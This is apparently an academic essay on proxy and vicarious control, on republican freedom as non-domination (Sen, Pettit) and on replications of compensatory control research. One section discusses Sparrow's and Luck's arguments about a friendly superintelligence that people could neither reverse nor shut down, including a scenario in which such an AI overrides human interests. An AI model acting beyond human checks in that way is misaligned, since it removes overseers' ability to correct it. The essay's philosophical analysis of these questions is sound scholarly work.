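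None of this tests the process that Rothbaum and colleagues describe, despite the similar names. The helper was no more powerful than the participant, and neither submitted to the other. In the first experiment, hearing the instructions did not significantly change how much the arms looked or felt like the participant's own. The second experiment, in which the helper snapped a rubber band against one wrist before and after the movements, found some sign of empathy. The second snap produced a smaller skin response than the first in most participants, but not in those who had heard matching instructions. However, the strength of this response was almost unrelated to how much control participants said they felt.

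The study suggests a different way for followers to feel some control. A party member who knows the leader's plans, or who has been hoping for the same policy, has already thought of the leader's action before it happens. Wegner and colleagues suggest that parents may feel a slight sense of authorship for this reason when a child wins an award. They expect this feeling to be weaker when someone acts unexpectedly. If that is right, followers should feel more in control under a predictable leader than under an equally powerful but erratic one. Rothbaum and colleagues would expect the leader's power to matter most, so an experiment could compare the two accounts.

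### Whether secondary control is control

Researchers have used "secondary control" to mean such different things that Morling and Evered looked for a common definition in their 2006 review, *Secondary Control Reviewed and Defined*. Their definition, quoted in *Simultaneous Development of a Multidimensional Fatalism Measure in English and Spanish*, requires a person both to adjust some aspect of herself and to accept circumstances as they are. Parker's *Perceived control and treatment interventions in competitive achievement settings* applies this definition to students and classes those who accept their situation without adjusting to it as having relinquished control. By this standard, an injured runner who accepts that she won't race again has secondary control if she takes up walking, but not if she stays on the sofa.

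The definition fits vicarious control less well. The man who joined the movement has adjusted himself by taking on the leader's opinions. But he may not accept his circumstances, and may have joined because he wants the leader to overturn them.

In a 2007 reply to Morling and Evered, Ellen Skinner questioned whether secondary control is control at all. Her 1996 guide had already listed it as a possible consequence of perceived control rather than a form of perceived control. The objection is strong if "control" means actual control, since learning to enjoy walking doesn't heal a runner's injured knee. And if every way of coping with a lack of control counts as another kind of control, it is hard to say who lacks control, apart from people in complete despair.

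The best reply is that secondary control is control over one's own reaction rather than over events. *Promoting Graduate Student Mental Health During COVID-19* uses the term for people's perceived ability to manage the effect of events on themselves. Students in the pandemic had little say over where they could travel, but they could affect how they responded. A student who learns to calm herself down has control in the ordinary sense, because she is less upset than she would have been if she had not tried.

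The reply works less well for vicarious control. The man without a job may be able to lift his mood by going to a rally, which would give him some control over his mood. But at the rally he feels that he shares the leader's power over the country, and he doesn't.

Other theorists keep both terms but rank one above the other. Heckhausen and Schulz give primacy to primary control, in a theory that *The control processes and subjective well-being of Chinese teachers* summarises. Since the 1980s, researchers have also debated whether cultures differ in how much people pursue each. Theorists who rank the two still call both control, so ranking doesn't answer Skinner.

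### Calling it acceptance or security

Rothbaum and colleagues wrote that whether one uses "control" for the secondary process is "not crucial". They cared about motivation, and argued against the helplessness theorists that many passive people strongly wanted to fit in with their surroundings. That disagreement is about facts, so it would remain whatever the process was called.

Their practical advice would also remain. They warn that a therapist who assumes a submissive patient has nothing to lose, and tries to talk him out of his attachments, may take away something he depends on. Their prediction about long failure would remain as well. They expect it to be hardest on people who rely on primary control, because these people have put everything into changing the situation and have nothing else to turn to. In a 1979 experiment by Pittman and Pittman, prolonged failure did reduce performance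 more in people with an internal locus of control than in people with an external one, though brief failure reduced it less. However, the results don't bear specifically on relying on powerful others.

Someone who sides with a powerful leader may be happier and less frightened, but his life won't go more the way he wants unless the leader responds to him or happens to want the same things. Describing his state as control obscures this by suggesting that he is less helpless about events, and a survey that recorded him as having high control would be misleading about his position.

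Neither "acceptance" nor "security" is quite the right replacement, though. "Acceptance" describes the runner well but not the political follower. "Security" is closer. Fromm wrote that people who submerge themselves in a greater power gain "a new security", but in the same sentence he wrote of a new pride, which "security" doesn't cover. Nor did the hockey victory make the Americans who celebrated it any safer. Research on compensatory control, in which people believe more firmly in an outside source of order when their own control seems low, suggests that people may instead want the world to seem orderly.

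A study could test whether followers want security or a share in power. People who want security should prefer a leader who reliably looks after them, even if he is not especially strong. People who want to share in power should prefer the strongest leader available and stay loyal even when he openly neglects them. If most followers left a strong but neglectful leader for a weaker and kinder one, the term "vicarious control" would poorly describe what they had been getting.

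## Whether a kind power that nobody can check leaves people in control

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued in the 1980s that people can be free in matters that somebody else decides for them. Effective freedom, as he called it, requires that things turn out as a person would choose, even if someone else makes the decision. The philosopher Philip Pettit agrees with much of this, but he thinks it also matters whether the decision-maker could stop caring about the person's wishes without anyone being able to intervene.

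### Freedom when others hold the levers

*Capability and Freedom* (Pettit, 2001) quotes two examples from a 1983 article by Sen. In the first, an unconscious hospital patient would not want a certain treatment. Her doctors think that withholding it will reduce her chances of recovery, but they withhold it because that is what she prefers. Sen thinks they have served her liberty well, even though she cannot choose or ask for anything at the time. In the second, police officers who prevent street crime serve the liberty of someone who doesn't want to be mugged, though she does not direct them.

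Sen reached this view through the liberal paradox, a theorem he had published in 1970 about rules for combining individual preferences into a social ranking. He proved that no such rule can give a consistent and complete ranking for every set of preferences, follow preferences that everybody shares, and give at least two people the final say over something in their own private sphere. Having the final say could mean making the choice oneself, or it could mean that what one would have chosen settles the matter, whoever makes the choice. The theorem holds on both readings, but Sen preferred the second as an account of liberty. *Liberty, Preference, and Choice* (1985) argues that Sen's defence of the theorem's treatment of liberty fails.

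Pettit says that to be free in this sense, a person must get what she wants because she wants it. If the doctors had withheld the treatment only because the hospital had run out of the drug, the patient would have been lucky. There are several ways to make the connection between wanting and getting more secure. The people in charge may follow her past instructions, or they may guess what she wants, knowing that she will dismiss them if they guess badly. She may also have what Pettit calls virtual control, where she puts up with an arrangement only because it gives her what she wants, and has it changed if it stops doing so.

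Pettit uses this idea to defend the police example against the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who had accused Sen of finding freedom where people's wants merely happened to be satisfied. Pettit argues that the police respond to a wish that citizens generally share, and that citizens would force the police to change if they stopped responding to it. This defence works for someone who wants what most citizens want. A homeless man who wants to sleep in a park that his neighbours want cleared has much less power over the police.

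### Whether outcomes change when wants change

Sen also requires that the outcome would still match a person's preference if that preference changed. Otherwise, as Pettit points out, a prisoner could become free by learning to prefer prison. In *Freedom of Choice* (1987), Sen criticises a similar idea in economics. Under standard consumer theory, a shopper is no worse off if the shops stop selling everything she could afford except the goods she was going to buy. Sen replies that she has less freedom, whether or not her wellbeing is affected.

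This suggests a second measure of control to set beside responsiveness to requests:

responsiveness to wants = P(outcome, if she wants it) − P(outcome, if she does not want it)

The lawyer in the earlier example scored 0.6 for responsiveness to requests (0.7 if his client asked, minus 0.1 if she did not). If she asks for the money whenever she wants it, and only then, his responsiveness to wants is also 0.6. The guardian who does what he thinks best scores 0 on both measures.

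Suppose a third woman has a guardian who knows her well and acts on what he sees she wants, without waiting to hear from her. If she wants the money, he pursues the debtor, and she has a 0.9 chance of getting it. If she doesn't want it, he leaves the debtor alone, and her chance is 0.1. His responsiveness to wants is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. But asking him makes no difference, since he already does what she wants.

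| Proxy | Responsiveness to requests | Responsiveness to wants |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Guardian who does what he thinks best | 0 | 0 |
| Guardian who does what she wants | 0 | 0.8 |

The second measure matters most for people who find it hard to ask. Suppose the lawyer's client is shy and asks for the money only half the times she wants it. Her chance of getting it when she wants it is then 0.4, halfway between 0.7 and 0.1, and his responsiveness to her wants drops to 0.3. The attentive guardian would still score 0.8 with an equally shy ward. Sen's patient is an extreme case because she cannot ask at all, yet her treatment depends on what she wants.

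A long record of satisfied wants does not prove that a proxy scores well. A guardian who happens to share his ward's tastes could please her for years and still score 0, and neither would find out until their tastes diverged. The same uncertainty applies to a generous ruler who accepts no petitions. His subjects have effective freedom only if a change in their wants would change what he provides.

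### The slave of a kind master

The attentive guardian could also change. Suppose he and his ward quarrel, he stops caring what she wants, and nobody can remove him. She goes from having a lot of effective freedom to having very little, even though she has lost no right or power.

Pettit argues that she was not free last week either. He says this follows from Sen's own reasoning, although Sen had not drawn that conclusion. If a person isn't free when she gets what she wants only because she happens to want the right thing, she also isn't free when she gets it only because a powerful person happens to like her. Pettit adapts the prisoner example to a slave whose master dislikes him and blocks everything he tries to do. If depending on favour did not matter, the slave could become free by learning to like his master, by not minding having to flatter him, or by getting better at hiding what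 he does. Pettit finds this as implausible as the idea that a prisoner could free himself by learning to like his cell.

Pettit takes this view from an older republican tradition, in which people were unfree if they lived under a master's power, however he treated them. Hobbes and Bentham instead defined freedom as the absence of interference. Pettit thinks the newer definition appealed to reformers like Bentham because it let them call women and servants free under kind masters, without demanding major changes to marriage and employment law.

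The republican term for being in someone's power is domination. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, quotes the definition from Pettit's 1997 book *Republicanism*. One person dominates another to the extent that he can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices that the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the person interfering to respect the other's interests as the other judges them. A tax inspector who must follow published rules and answer appeals can therefore interfere in someone's life without dominating them. A kind master who never interferes with his slave still dominates him, because he could interfere whenever he liked.

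The guardian and the lawyer differ in what would happen if they stopped caring. Nobody can restrain the guardian, so his responsiveness to the ward's wants could fall from 0.8 to 0. A client whose lawyer loses interest can complain about him or hire another, so his responsiveness to her wants might fall from 0.6 to 0.4 while she does so. Pettit doesn't put numbers on this, but his view implies that the client is freer than the ward even though the ward is currently more likely to get what she wants.

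Pettit's most detailed example is an oil-rich ruler who decides, perhaps on a whim, to spend his income on his poor subjects. The ruler sets up generous food centres, hires excellent teachers from abroad, subsidises helicopters for public use, and flies seriously ill people to the best hospitals in the world. Nobody has to use these services. Pettit accepts that the people are much better off and that the ruler will probably stay generous. But he thinks they still lack what Sen calls capability, the freedom to live in ways they value, because the ruler could stop at any time.

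### What would remove domination

Pettit argues that people can control a government without directing it in three ways. The government may fear how they would react if it ignored them. It may respond to activists who speak for them, just as a consumer movement speaks for shoppers who never attend a meeting. Or the rules may ensure that rulers lose when the people they govern lose, such as by making rulers live under their own laws. Pettit adds that the last two count as control only if people accept the arrangement because it serves their preferences. He admits that such control may be very modest and that people hold it collectively.

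People also need a way to contest particular decisions. Sparrow quotes Pettit's view that every interest and idea guiding a state must be open to challenge from every part of society. Being able to leave also helps, if there is somewhere better to go. A tenant can change lawyers, for example. But a servant who can only exchange one unchecked master for another remains under unchecked power, even if competition for servants makes both masters behave better.

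If the law obliges doctors to follow the wishes of Sen's patient, and her family can take them to court, she does not depend on the doctors' goodwill even while she is unconscious. If the doctors follow her wishes only because they are decent people, she gets the same care, but Pettit's argument implies that she isn't free.

In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Sen replies with the example of a disabled person who cannot leave her house without help. In one case, nobody helps her. In another, she has helpers, who may be volunteers acting out of goodwill, and can go out whenever she likes. In a third, she has well-paid servants who must obey her. The republican view counts her as unfree when she depends on volunteers, as well as when nobody helps. Sen thinks an account of freedom should also include the large difference between being stuck at home and being able to go out. For him, dependence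 still matters, but as one aspect of freedom among several.

Pettit could answer that he does recognize the difference, but as an improvement in her life rather than in her freedom. He and Sen would then disagree only about whether to call that improvement freedom. *Some Reflections on Capability and Republican Freedom* argues that the two views converge if a list of capabilities explicitly includes self-respect and dignity, as the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's does. The woman with volunteers would then be able to go out but might lack another capability on the list, such as self-respect.

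Sen also thinks that processes matter as well as outcomes. In *Human Rights and Capabilities*, he separates the opportunities people have from the fairness and freedom of the processes they go through. His example is a woman called Natasha who decides to go out for the evening. If self-appointed guardians of society force her to stay in, she loses an opportunity. If they order her to go out, she still has the evening she planned, but she has good reason to resent the order. So Sen can object to the kind master, too, without saying that the master's slave is no freer than a cruel master's.

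### Whether the probability of interference is what matters

Critics of the republican view, including the philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, argue that freedom depends on how probable interference is. Suppose a kind master has a 1% chance each year of turning cruel, while an elected government, despite its courts and elections, has a 2% chance each year of doing someone comparable harm. On this view, a person may well be freer under the master. If the mere possibility of interference made people unfree, almost nobody would be free, since any ten neighbours could overpower one person if they wanted to.

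Pettit allows that dependence comes in degrees, according to how hard it is for others to impose their will. This helps to distinguish the neighbours, who would face the police, from the master, who faces no such obstacle. As for the kind master, Pettit says the oil-rich ruler's subjects lack capability however likely the ruler is to stay generous. He also imagines that they can improve their prospects by flattering the ruler, his family and his favourites, which makes the generosity even more secure, but he thinks they lose their status as persons by doing so.

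The critics can accept much of this. Someone who has to flatter a ruler cannot both speak her mind and keep her benefits, so she has already lost an option, and a theory based on probability can include that loss. It can also include risks that build up slowly. A 1% risk each year becomes a risk of about one in three over 40 years (1 − 0.99^40 ≈ 0.33), and it could be higher if the master's son takes over and is less kind.

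The remaining dispute is about a master so dependably kind that nobody needs to flatter him. His slave still has a grievance, because the master can take back everything the slave has and owes him no explanation. But it's less clear that the grievance is about control, since the slave's life would go as he wanted whatever he came to want. Pettit's argument seems strongest here as an argument about standing. In practice, though, it would be hard to know that a master was this dependable. His good conduct so far shows only how he behaves when kindness suits him, and nobody is in a position to find out more by opposing him.

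### Sparrow's argument about a friendly superintelligence

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that if people were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, thinks this would be a disaster even with the kindest of owners. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out Sparrow's argument in steps, which come to roughly this:

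1. People should want to be free.
2. If they should want to be free, they should not want anything to dominate them.
3. A friendly superintelligence would be able to interfere arbitrarily in people's choices, and so would dominate them.
4. So people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Few people would deny the first premise outright. The second follows if freedom is the absence of domination, as Pettit holds. Someone who thinks freedom depends on the probability of interference would reject the second premise, because a dominator who was very unlikely to interfere would take away little of people's freedom. Sen could accept that domination takes away one aspect of freedom but add that a superintelligence might expand another by helping people live as they choose.

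Sparrow focuses mostly on the third premise and considers several ways friendliness might prevent domination. The AI might interfere only when this was in people's interests, but a benevolent dictator might do the same and would still be a dictator. The AI might also ask people what they wanted and then carry it out, much as a civil service does for a parliament. Sparrow sees some merit in this argument, but he points out that citizens can ultimately overthrow a government that stops listening to them, and he doubts that they could overthrow a superintelligence.

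Sparrow argues that even if designers could guarantee that the AI would never want to harm anyone, it could still do so if it wanted to, and republicans object to that capacity itself. He accepts that people would keep their freedom if the AI's design made it impossible for it to want to act against their interests. But he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and he isn't sure that something limited in this way would be an agent. Fixing its motives would also be risky, because its idea of people's interests might differ from their own.

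Sparrow also applies Pettit's test of whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. He expects people to fail it with a superintelligence. They would have reason to pander to it, as cats and dogs work to please the people who feed them, and they would find it harder to make plans while worrying about how the AI would respond.

The third premise depends heavily on the assumption that people would have no effective check on a superintelligence. Sparrow takes this assumption from other writers and calls it an article of faith among them. If people could reliably reverse the AI's decisions or shut it down, his argument would give them much less reason to worry about domination. The argument would also give them a reason to insist on such checks even if they were sure the AI was friendly.

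The conclusion is also stronger than the premises support, unless freedom outweighs everything else. Sparrow grants that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, though he thinks the benefits would have to be spectacular. So his argument shows at most that a friendly superintelligence would have a serious drawback, which people would have to weigh against its benefits.

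### Luck's comparison with God

Luck, a philosopher at Charles Sturt University, accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people. By "friendly" he means generally well disposed to them, even if some of its goals differ from theirs. He rejects the first premise, that people should not want anything to dominate them, at least as it stands. His argument replaces the superintelligence with God. If God could interfere in people's choices without their having any control over this, the premise implies that they should not want God to exist. Luck expects this to trouble anyone who would like there to be a God, whether or not they believe in one.

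Luck borrows his idea of God from the philosopher Richard Swinburne, who describes an all-powerful and all-knowing being who is perfectly free and therefore perfectly good. He means this abstract being, not the God who let Job's children die. For Luck's argument, God needs only as much power, knowledge and goodness as the AI has, and need never intervene.

Luck then finds that each of Sparrow's reasons also applies to God. People could not control God's interference, even though it would be benevolent. God might consult them, but they could not overthrow God or meet God as an equal. A perfectly good God also cannot have immoral desires, yet people don't usually conclude that God is not an agent. This last comparison favors the AI, because it suggests that a superintelligence could be friendly by nature and still be an agent.

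Since Luck finds no relevant difference, he changes the first premise. He now argues that people should want to be free, but not so free that nothing could dominate them for the right reasons. He supports this by imagining two futures in which a friendly superintelligence helps make humanity rich and decadent, and people decide to attack other civilisations to protect their luxury. In the first, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all sentient life elsewhere. In the second, the AI can act against those interests and stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, even though the AI dominates people in it.

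Luck also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should be able to dominate their children, because removing this power altogether would deprive children of the care and intimacy they need. He uses the example to show that domination can be acceptable, though he thinks it still has drawbacks, and he doesn't claim that adults are like children. Others should stop a parent who burns a child with a cigarette, but it would be wrong for them to step in whenever a parent scolds a child a little too harshly.

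These examples show that people should sometimes accept interference they cannot individually prevent. They give weaker support to the claim that nobody should be able to check whoever interferes. In the story about the aliens, the AI protects third parties, which is different from overruling people for their own good. When a court takes a child from a violent parent, the parent can appeal and voters can change the law, so Pettit would not call that domination. Parents have a great deal of unchecked power over small children, but teachers and doctors may notice abuse, and the children grow up. Gheaus herself wants the arrangement with the least domination that still gives children what they need.

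The comparison with God holds for power, since people could not resist either being. Anyone who thinks unchecked power is always bad should therefore think God's power is bad too, and some people will happily accept that. But the comparison is much weaker on reliability. Luck's God is good by definition, and so could not turn cruel or withdraw favour on a whim. A superintelligence would have whatever motives its makers managed to give it, and they might make a mistake they could not detect or correct. Someone can therefore welcome a perfectly good God and still refuse to build an AI that is merely supposed to be good.

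Luck partly anticipates this. He says he is not particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to dominate people, and he claims only that, if it were, their loss of freedom would not make its existence bad. In practice, his revised premise would require people to judge the superintelligence's reasons before it had power over them, because they could not take the power back if they were wrong.

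## Whether people turn to God, government and leaders when they lose control

The psychologist Aaron Kay and his colleagues have argued since 2008 that feeling powerless makes people more inclined to believe in protectors and to trust them. On their account, a man who loses his job may come to believe more firmly that God has a plan, or that the government knows what it is doing, because he can no longer tell himself that he is in charge. If they are right, feeling powerless would make people judge a powerful being's motives less reliably.

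### A need for order

Kay's compensatory control theory starts from the claim that people find it distressing to see the world as random. They can protect themselves from this distress by believing that either they or somebody else is in control, because events that someone controls don't happen by chance. In-Mind's *Sense-making through science* compares this to keeping a glass full. Personal control fills part of the glass and outside control fills the rest, so when one falls, the person tops the glass up with the other.

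*Compensatory control and the appeal of a structured world* (Landau, Kay and Whitson, 2015) lists several ways people try to restore a sense of control. They may strengthen their belief in their own abilities, or side with outside systems that seem to act on their behalf. They may also look for clear rules about which actions lead to which results, or come to prefer simple, consistent explanations.

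In this theory, people need order, not influence. Someone who thinks God runs the universe by a fixed plan believes in a controller whom prayer can't sway. In the terms used earlier, God's responsiveness to requests would be 0, but the belief would still meet the person's need for order, without any proxy control in Bandura's sense. He doesn't need vicarious control either, because he can find the plan reassuring without feeling that he shares in God's power.

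However, order may matter partly because it lets people influence events. Gibbs, Kim and colleagues (2023) describe personal agency as resting on an orderly world. A shopkeeper who has no say over judges can still plan her business if she trusts the courts to enforce contracts. If she thought the courts decided cases at random, she would have less reason to think that her own choices mattered.

It is less clear whether the controller has to be kind. A tyrant who punished people strictly by the rules would provide plenty of order. But Landau and colleagues describe systems that seem to act on a person's behalf, which would exclude a tyrant.

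### The first experiments

In *God and the government*, Kay, Gaucher and colleagues (2008) reported four experiments and an international survey. In the first experiment, participants wrote about a recent pleasant event over which they had either total control or no control. The event had to be pleasant so that a bad memory couldn't explain the results. Participants then rated their belief in God, with half answering questions about God as a controller of events and half about God as a creator.

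People who had recalled an event outside their control believed more strongly in a controlling God, but their belief in a creator did not change. This matters to the theory because if people turned to God only for comfort, a creator might have comforted them just as well.

But the main result came from only about nine people per group. Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2019), in *Compensatory control and religious beliefs*, later calculated that a study this small had a 12% to 17% chance of detecting an effect of the size that meta-analyses suggest. When a study with so little power does detect one, it usually overestimates the effect's size.

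The other studies extended the idea from God to government. Patheos' *Out of control* (2009) describes one in which some participants watched a video that portrayed the government as bad at keeping order. Everyone then tried to make a green circle appear on a screen by pressing a key. Nobody had any control over the circle, but people who had seen the video were more likely to think they did. According to the theory, they had lost some faith in outside control and made up for it with more faith in their own.

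In the survey, which covered 67 countries, people who felt they had less control over their lives were more likely to want the government to take more responsibility, except in countries with corrupt governments. This fits the idea that only a government that seems to be on people's side can make up for a lack of personal control. A more ordinary explanation is that people with little control over their lives are often poor, and poor people have more to gain from public services unless officials steal the money.

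Laurin, Kay and Moscovitch (2008), in *On the belief in God*, examined the role of anxiety. They asked 47 people to imagine being alone at night and followed by somebody. In one version they phoned the police, who saved them, and in the other the police turned up without being called. Participants who felt more anxious afterwards believed more strongly in a controlling God, but only if they had imagined the version without the phone call.

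The experimenters treated phoning the police as personal control, although it is a clear case of proxy control. The police do the rescuing in both versions, so the experiment compares having a proxy one can call with having one who happens to arrive. If the result is sound, being able to call for help may protect people's sense of control about as well as acting alone, as Bandura and Yamaguchi would both expect.

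There are reasons to doubt the result, though. The experimenters assigned the endings but not the anxiety, so the anxious participants may have differed from the calm ones to begin with. As Patheos points out, the participants who stood out most were those who imagined the unexpected rescue and stayed calm, and they had very low belief in God. Perhaps people who stay calm during a frightening story are also less religious. That doesn't explain why the pattern was absent among participants who imagined the other ending, but chance could explain it, since only 47 people were divided between the two endings.

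Kay and another group of colleagues then tested whether God and government can replace each other. Scientific American's *In God We Trust* describes their four studies, published in 2010. In the first, Malaysian students answered questions two weeks before and two weeks after a general election. Before the election, when the government's future was uncertain, they defended it less and believed more in a controlling God. Other things could also have changed over that month, so the next study was an experiment. Canadian students read an invented article saying either that their government was close to collapse or that it had never been in better shape. Those who read that it was close to collapse believed more strongly in a controlling God.

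A third study found that doubts about the government did not affect belief in God as a source of meaning. This makes it less likely that participants had turned to God because they felt less proud of their country. In the last study, some participants read a fake scientific article arguing that even if God existed, God could not control anything in the universe. These participants rated their political system more favourably than those who read an article arguing the opposite.

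### The large replication

Hoogeveen and colleagues, including Kay, repeated the first of the 2008 experiments with 829 people, 438 in the Netherlands and 391 in the United States. They agreed their predictions and analyses with reviewers before collecting data, so they could not choose a flattering analysis afterwards. They used the original memory task and the same two questions about a controlling God, but left out the questions about a creator. They expected a stronger effect in the United States, because Americans are more religious and have a weaker welfare state to fall back on.

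There was no sign of the effect in either country. On a scale from 1 to 7, average belief in a controlling God was:

| Country | After recalling an event they controlled | After recalling an event they did not control |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 2.76 | 2.55 |
| United States | 3.20 | 3.37 |

A non-significant result doesn't by itself show that there is no effect, so Hoogeveen and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The Dutch data were 5.41 times more likely if the memory task had no effect than if it raised belief, and the American data were 11.16 times more likely. Someone who initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely should end up about 84% confident that there was no effect from the Dutch data alone (5.41 ÷ 6.41), and about 92% from the American data alone (11.16 ÷ 12.16).

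The memory task also failed to lower people's general sense of control. Participants asked to recall an uncontrollable event did remember having much less control over it, but they felt just as much in control of their lives as the others did. One could therefore say that the experiment never tested the theory.

That defence also casts doubt on the original result, because Kay and colleagues used the same task. If the task doesn't lower people's sense of control, something else must explain their result, and with groups of nine, chance is an obvious candidate. They checked that the task worked in a separate pilot study, but not in the main experiment, because they expected that answering the questions about God would already have restored participants' sense of control. Such a recovery can't explain the task's failure in the replication, where belief in God did not rise.

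Hoogeveen and colleagues suggest two reasons why the task had so little effect. One is that pleasant surprises aren't threatening. One participant recalled feeling appreciated when a neighbour quietly paid the bill at a dinner. *Lacking Control* supports this explanation. In its two experiments, people who lacked control in bad circumstances were more likely to see patterns in meaningless images, while people who lacked control in good circumstances saw fewer than people with full control.

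Alternatively, remembering an event for a few minutes may be too weak to change how people see their lives. Van Elk and Lodder (2018), in *Experimental manipulations of control do not increase illusory pattern perception*, ran seven experiments that tried to lower people's sense of control. They found no effect on magical thinking, conspiracy beliefs, paranormal beliefs or the tendency to detect living agents. These results are a wider problem for the theory because much of its experimental support comes from such tasks.

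### Earlier tests and what remains of the theory

Before running their replication, Hoogeveen and colleagues combined the earlier tests of the effect on belief in a controlling God. The combined results seemed to give strong evidence for the effect, although they varied a lot. Most of the individual studies gave only weak evidence, and one gave moderate evidence against it. The only compelling result came from a 2016 poster. Its graph appeared to show an average belief of about 7.8 in the group without control, on a scale that supposedly stopped at 7. Hoogeveen and colleagues wrote to the poster's authors but got no reply.

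Landau and colleagues had also combined 55 studies of threats to control, covering many outcomes besides belief in God, and found a moderate average effect (a correlation of 0.24) with no sign of publication bias. Van Elk and Lodder reanalysed these studies and found strong evidence that null results were missing. After correcting for this, they estimated an effect of about 0.19. Such corrections are rough, and van Elk and Lodder's seven experiments suggest that the true effect could be lower, at least for some outcomes.

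The survey evidence has held up better. Among the Americans in the replication, those who felt less in control of their lives believed more strongly in a controlling God. This link is very unlikely to be a fluke (Bayes factor = 1,185), but it is weak (Kendall's tau = −0.144). In a random pair of these Americans, ignoring ties, the one who felt less in control would be the stronger believer about 57% of the time. There was no link in the Dutch sample.

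Hoogeveen and colleagues suggest that Dutch people who feel powerless may look to the government or to science instead, though they didn't test this. They also point out that in the United States, belief in God could lead people to report less control, rather than the other way around. Someone who believes that God decides what happens has a logical reason to say that she is not in control, even if she has never felt a loss of control that needed compensating.

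It now looks doubtful that briefly reminding people of their lack of control makes them believe in God. The claim that God and government can replace each other has been challenged less strongly, since the replication did not test it, but Hoogeveen and colleagues rated the evidence from Kay's own experiments as moderate at best. The theory could still be right about severe losses of control. A war or a serious illness might turn people to God even if recalling a pleasant event does not, and Hoogeveen and colleagues think it plausible that churches and temples fill up at such times. Even then, researchers would have to show that people came for a sense of order, rather than for company, practical help or hope of an afterlife. Gibbs and colleagues argue that culture may also limit the theory, because it affects whether people experience low personal control as a threat to order.

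### Whether depending on someone makes people trust them

Compensatory control theory concerns what people do when they feel they have little control. A closely related question is whether people trust a particular authority more simply because they need it. *The legitimation of inequality*, by the psychologist Van der Toorn, summarises five studies on this that she published with Tom Tyler and John Jost in 2011. They assessed legitimacy by asking people how much they trusted an authority, had confidence in it and were willing to defer to it. In schools, politics and the law, people who depended more on an authority considered it more legitimate.

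On its own, this could mean that people choose to depend on authorities they already trust. So the researchers also ran two experiments in which they decided who would be more dependent. The more dependent participants considered the authority more legitimate and complied with more of its extra requests. They also judged their outcomes more favourably, although both groups received the same outcomes.

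This last result matters most for proxy control. If it is right, dependent people not only forgive a proxy's poor results but also see them as better than other people would. Flattery could also explain the result, because people have a reason to flatter someone they depend on. Participants who thought the authority might see their answers may have given generous ratings they didn't believe.

Van der Toorn and her colleagues explain the findings with system justification theory, which holds that people are motivated to see the arrangements they live under as fair. A worker who cannot afford to leave her job would find it painful to think that her boss had no right to his position. *A sense of powerlessness fosters system justification* (van der Toorn, Feinberg and colleagues, 2015) reports that, in a national sample of American employees, those who depended more on their jobs financially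 saw their supervisors as more legitimate. One might have expected the opposite, since people who can easily quit should be less likely to stay with a bad supervisor.

The same group found that making people feel powerless led them to justify differences between races, classes and sexes, even after reading explanations that blamed the system. Those experiments relied on priming, so they need a large replication like that of the belief-in-God experiment.

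Depending on a government can also make people see it as less legitimate. In a survey experiment, 2,677 people in the Netherlands, France, Poland, Ukraine and Russia read about a government handing out aid after a flood. They saw the government as more legitimate if it shared the aid fairly, followed fair procedures and gave them something. But depending on it made them see it as less legitimate, contrary to system justification theory. Perhaps people who badly need help pay closer attention to how the government treats them, or resent needing help.

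People who need a proxy may also avoid examining its conduct. Steven Shepherd and Aaron Kay argued in 2012 that people who find an issue such as the economy too complicated feel more dependent on the government to manage it, and so trust it more. To protect that trust, they avoid learning about the issue. This would make misplaced trust last longer, because the people with the most reason to check on the government would tend to avoid doing so.

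### Preferring a dominant leader

People who lose control may also change which proxy they want. Kakkar and Sivanathan (2017), in *When the appeal of a dominant leader trumps a prestige leader*, distinguish dominant leaders, who rise by being forceful and inducing fear, from prestige leaders, who rise by having skills that others admire. They argue that economic trouble makes people feel they lack personal control and then look for a dominant leader, who seems more able to act decisively for them.

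Kakkar and Sivanathan ran their first study on the day of the last presidential debate of 2016. They asked 750 Americans how they would vote and matched the answers to unemployment, poverty and empty housing in each person's postal area. A separate group had rated Donald Trump as more dominant and less prestigious than Hillary Clinton. People in areas with more economic trouble were more likely to prefer Trump to Clinton, even after the researchers allowed for each person's politics and income. But people in these areas were also more likely to reject both candidates, which suggests some of them were unhappy with Clinton or with politics in general.

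The second study avoided this problem by asking 1,403 Americans what kind of leader they wanted for their own town or city. People in areas with more economic trouble wanted a more dominant and less prestigious leader. The third study combined the answers of 138,323 people in 69 countries with national unemployment figures. Where unemployment had risen, people were more likely to favour a strong leader who doesn't have to bother with parliament and elections. A sense of lacking personal control statistically explained part of the link, as the theory predicts.

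Pettit thinks people need checks such as parliaments and elections to control a government. So if Kakkar and Sivanathan are right, people who feel they have lost control may support giving up some of the control they still have. The leader might get them jobs, but they would find it harder to remove him if he didn't. But people who have lost their jobs under an elected parliament may reasonably conclude that their influence over it was never worth much.

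Jiménez, Flitton and Mesoudi (2021), in *When do people prefer dominant over prestigious political leaders?*, dispute much of this. Using some of the same international data, they found that economic uncertainty predicted a preference for prestigious leaders as well as dominant ones. This makes sense, because a country in recession needs a competent leader at least as much as a forceful one. They also reanalysed the American voting data and found that political ideology predicted the choice between Trump and Clinton better than economic uncertainty did.

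Jiménez and colleagues also found that people see leaders who share their ideology as prestigious and leaders who oppose it as dominant. Many of Trump's voters, who admired him as a businessman and negotiator, would therefore not have thought they were choosing dominance over prestige. Hard times may make people want a more capable proxy, but the evidence that they specifically want a forceful one is mixed.

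### Reading people's trust in a proxy

When people say they trust a proxy, their answer is weaker evidence that it has served them well if they trust it partly because they have no alternative. Suppose patients in a town with one hospital rate its trustworthiness 8 out of 10 on average, while patients in a city with five hospitals rate theirs 7. If having nowhere else to go adds 2 points to people's ratings, the town's patients would have given their hospital only 6 if they had had a choice, which is lower than the city's 7.

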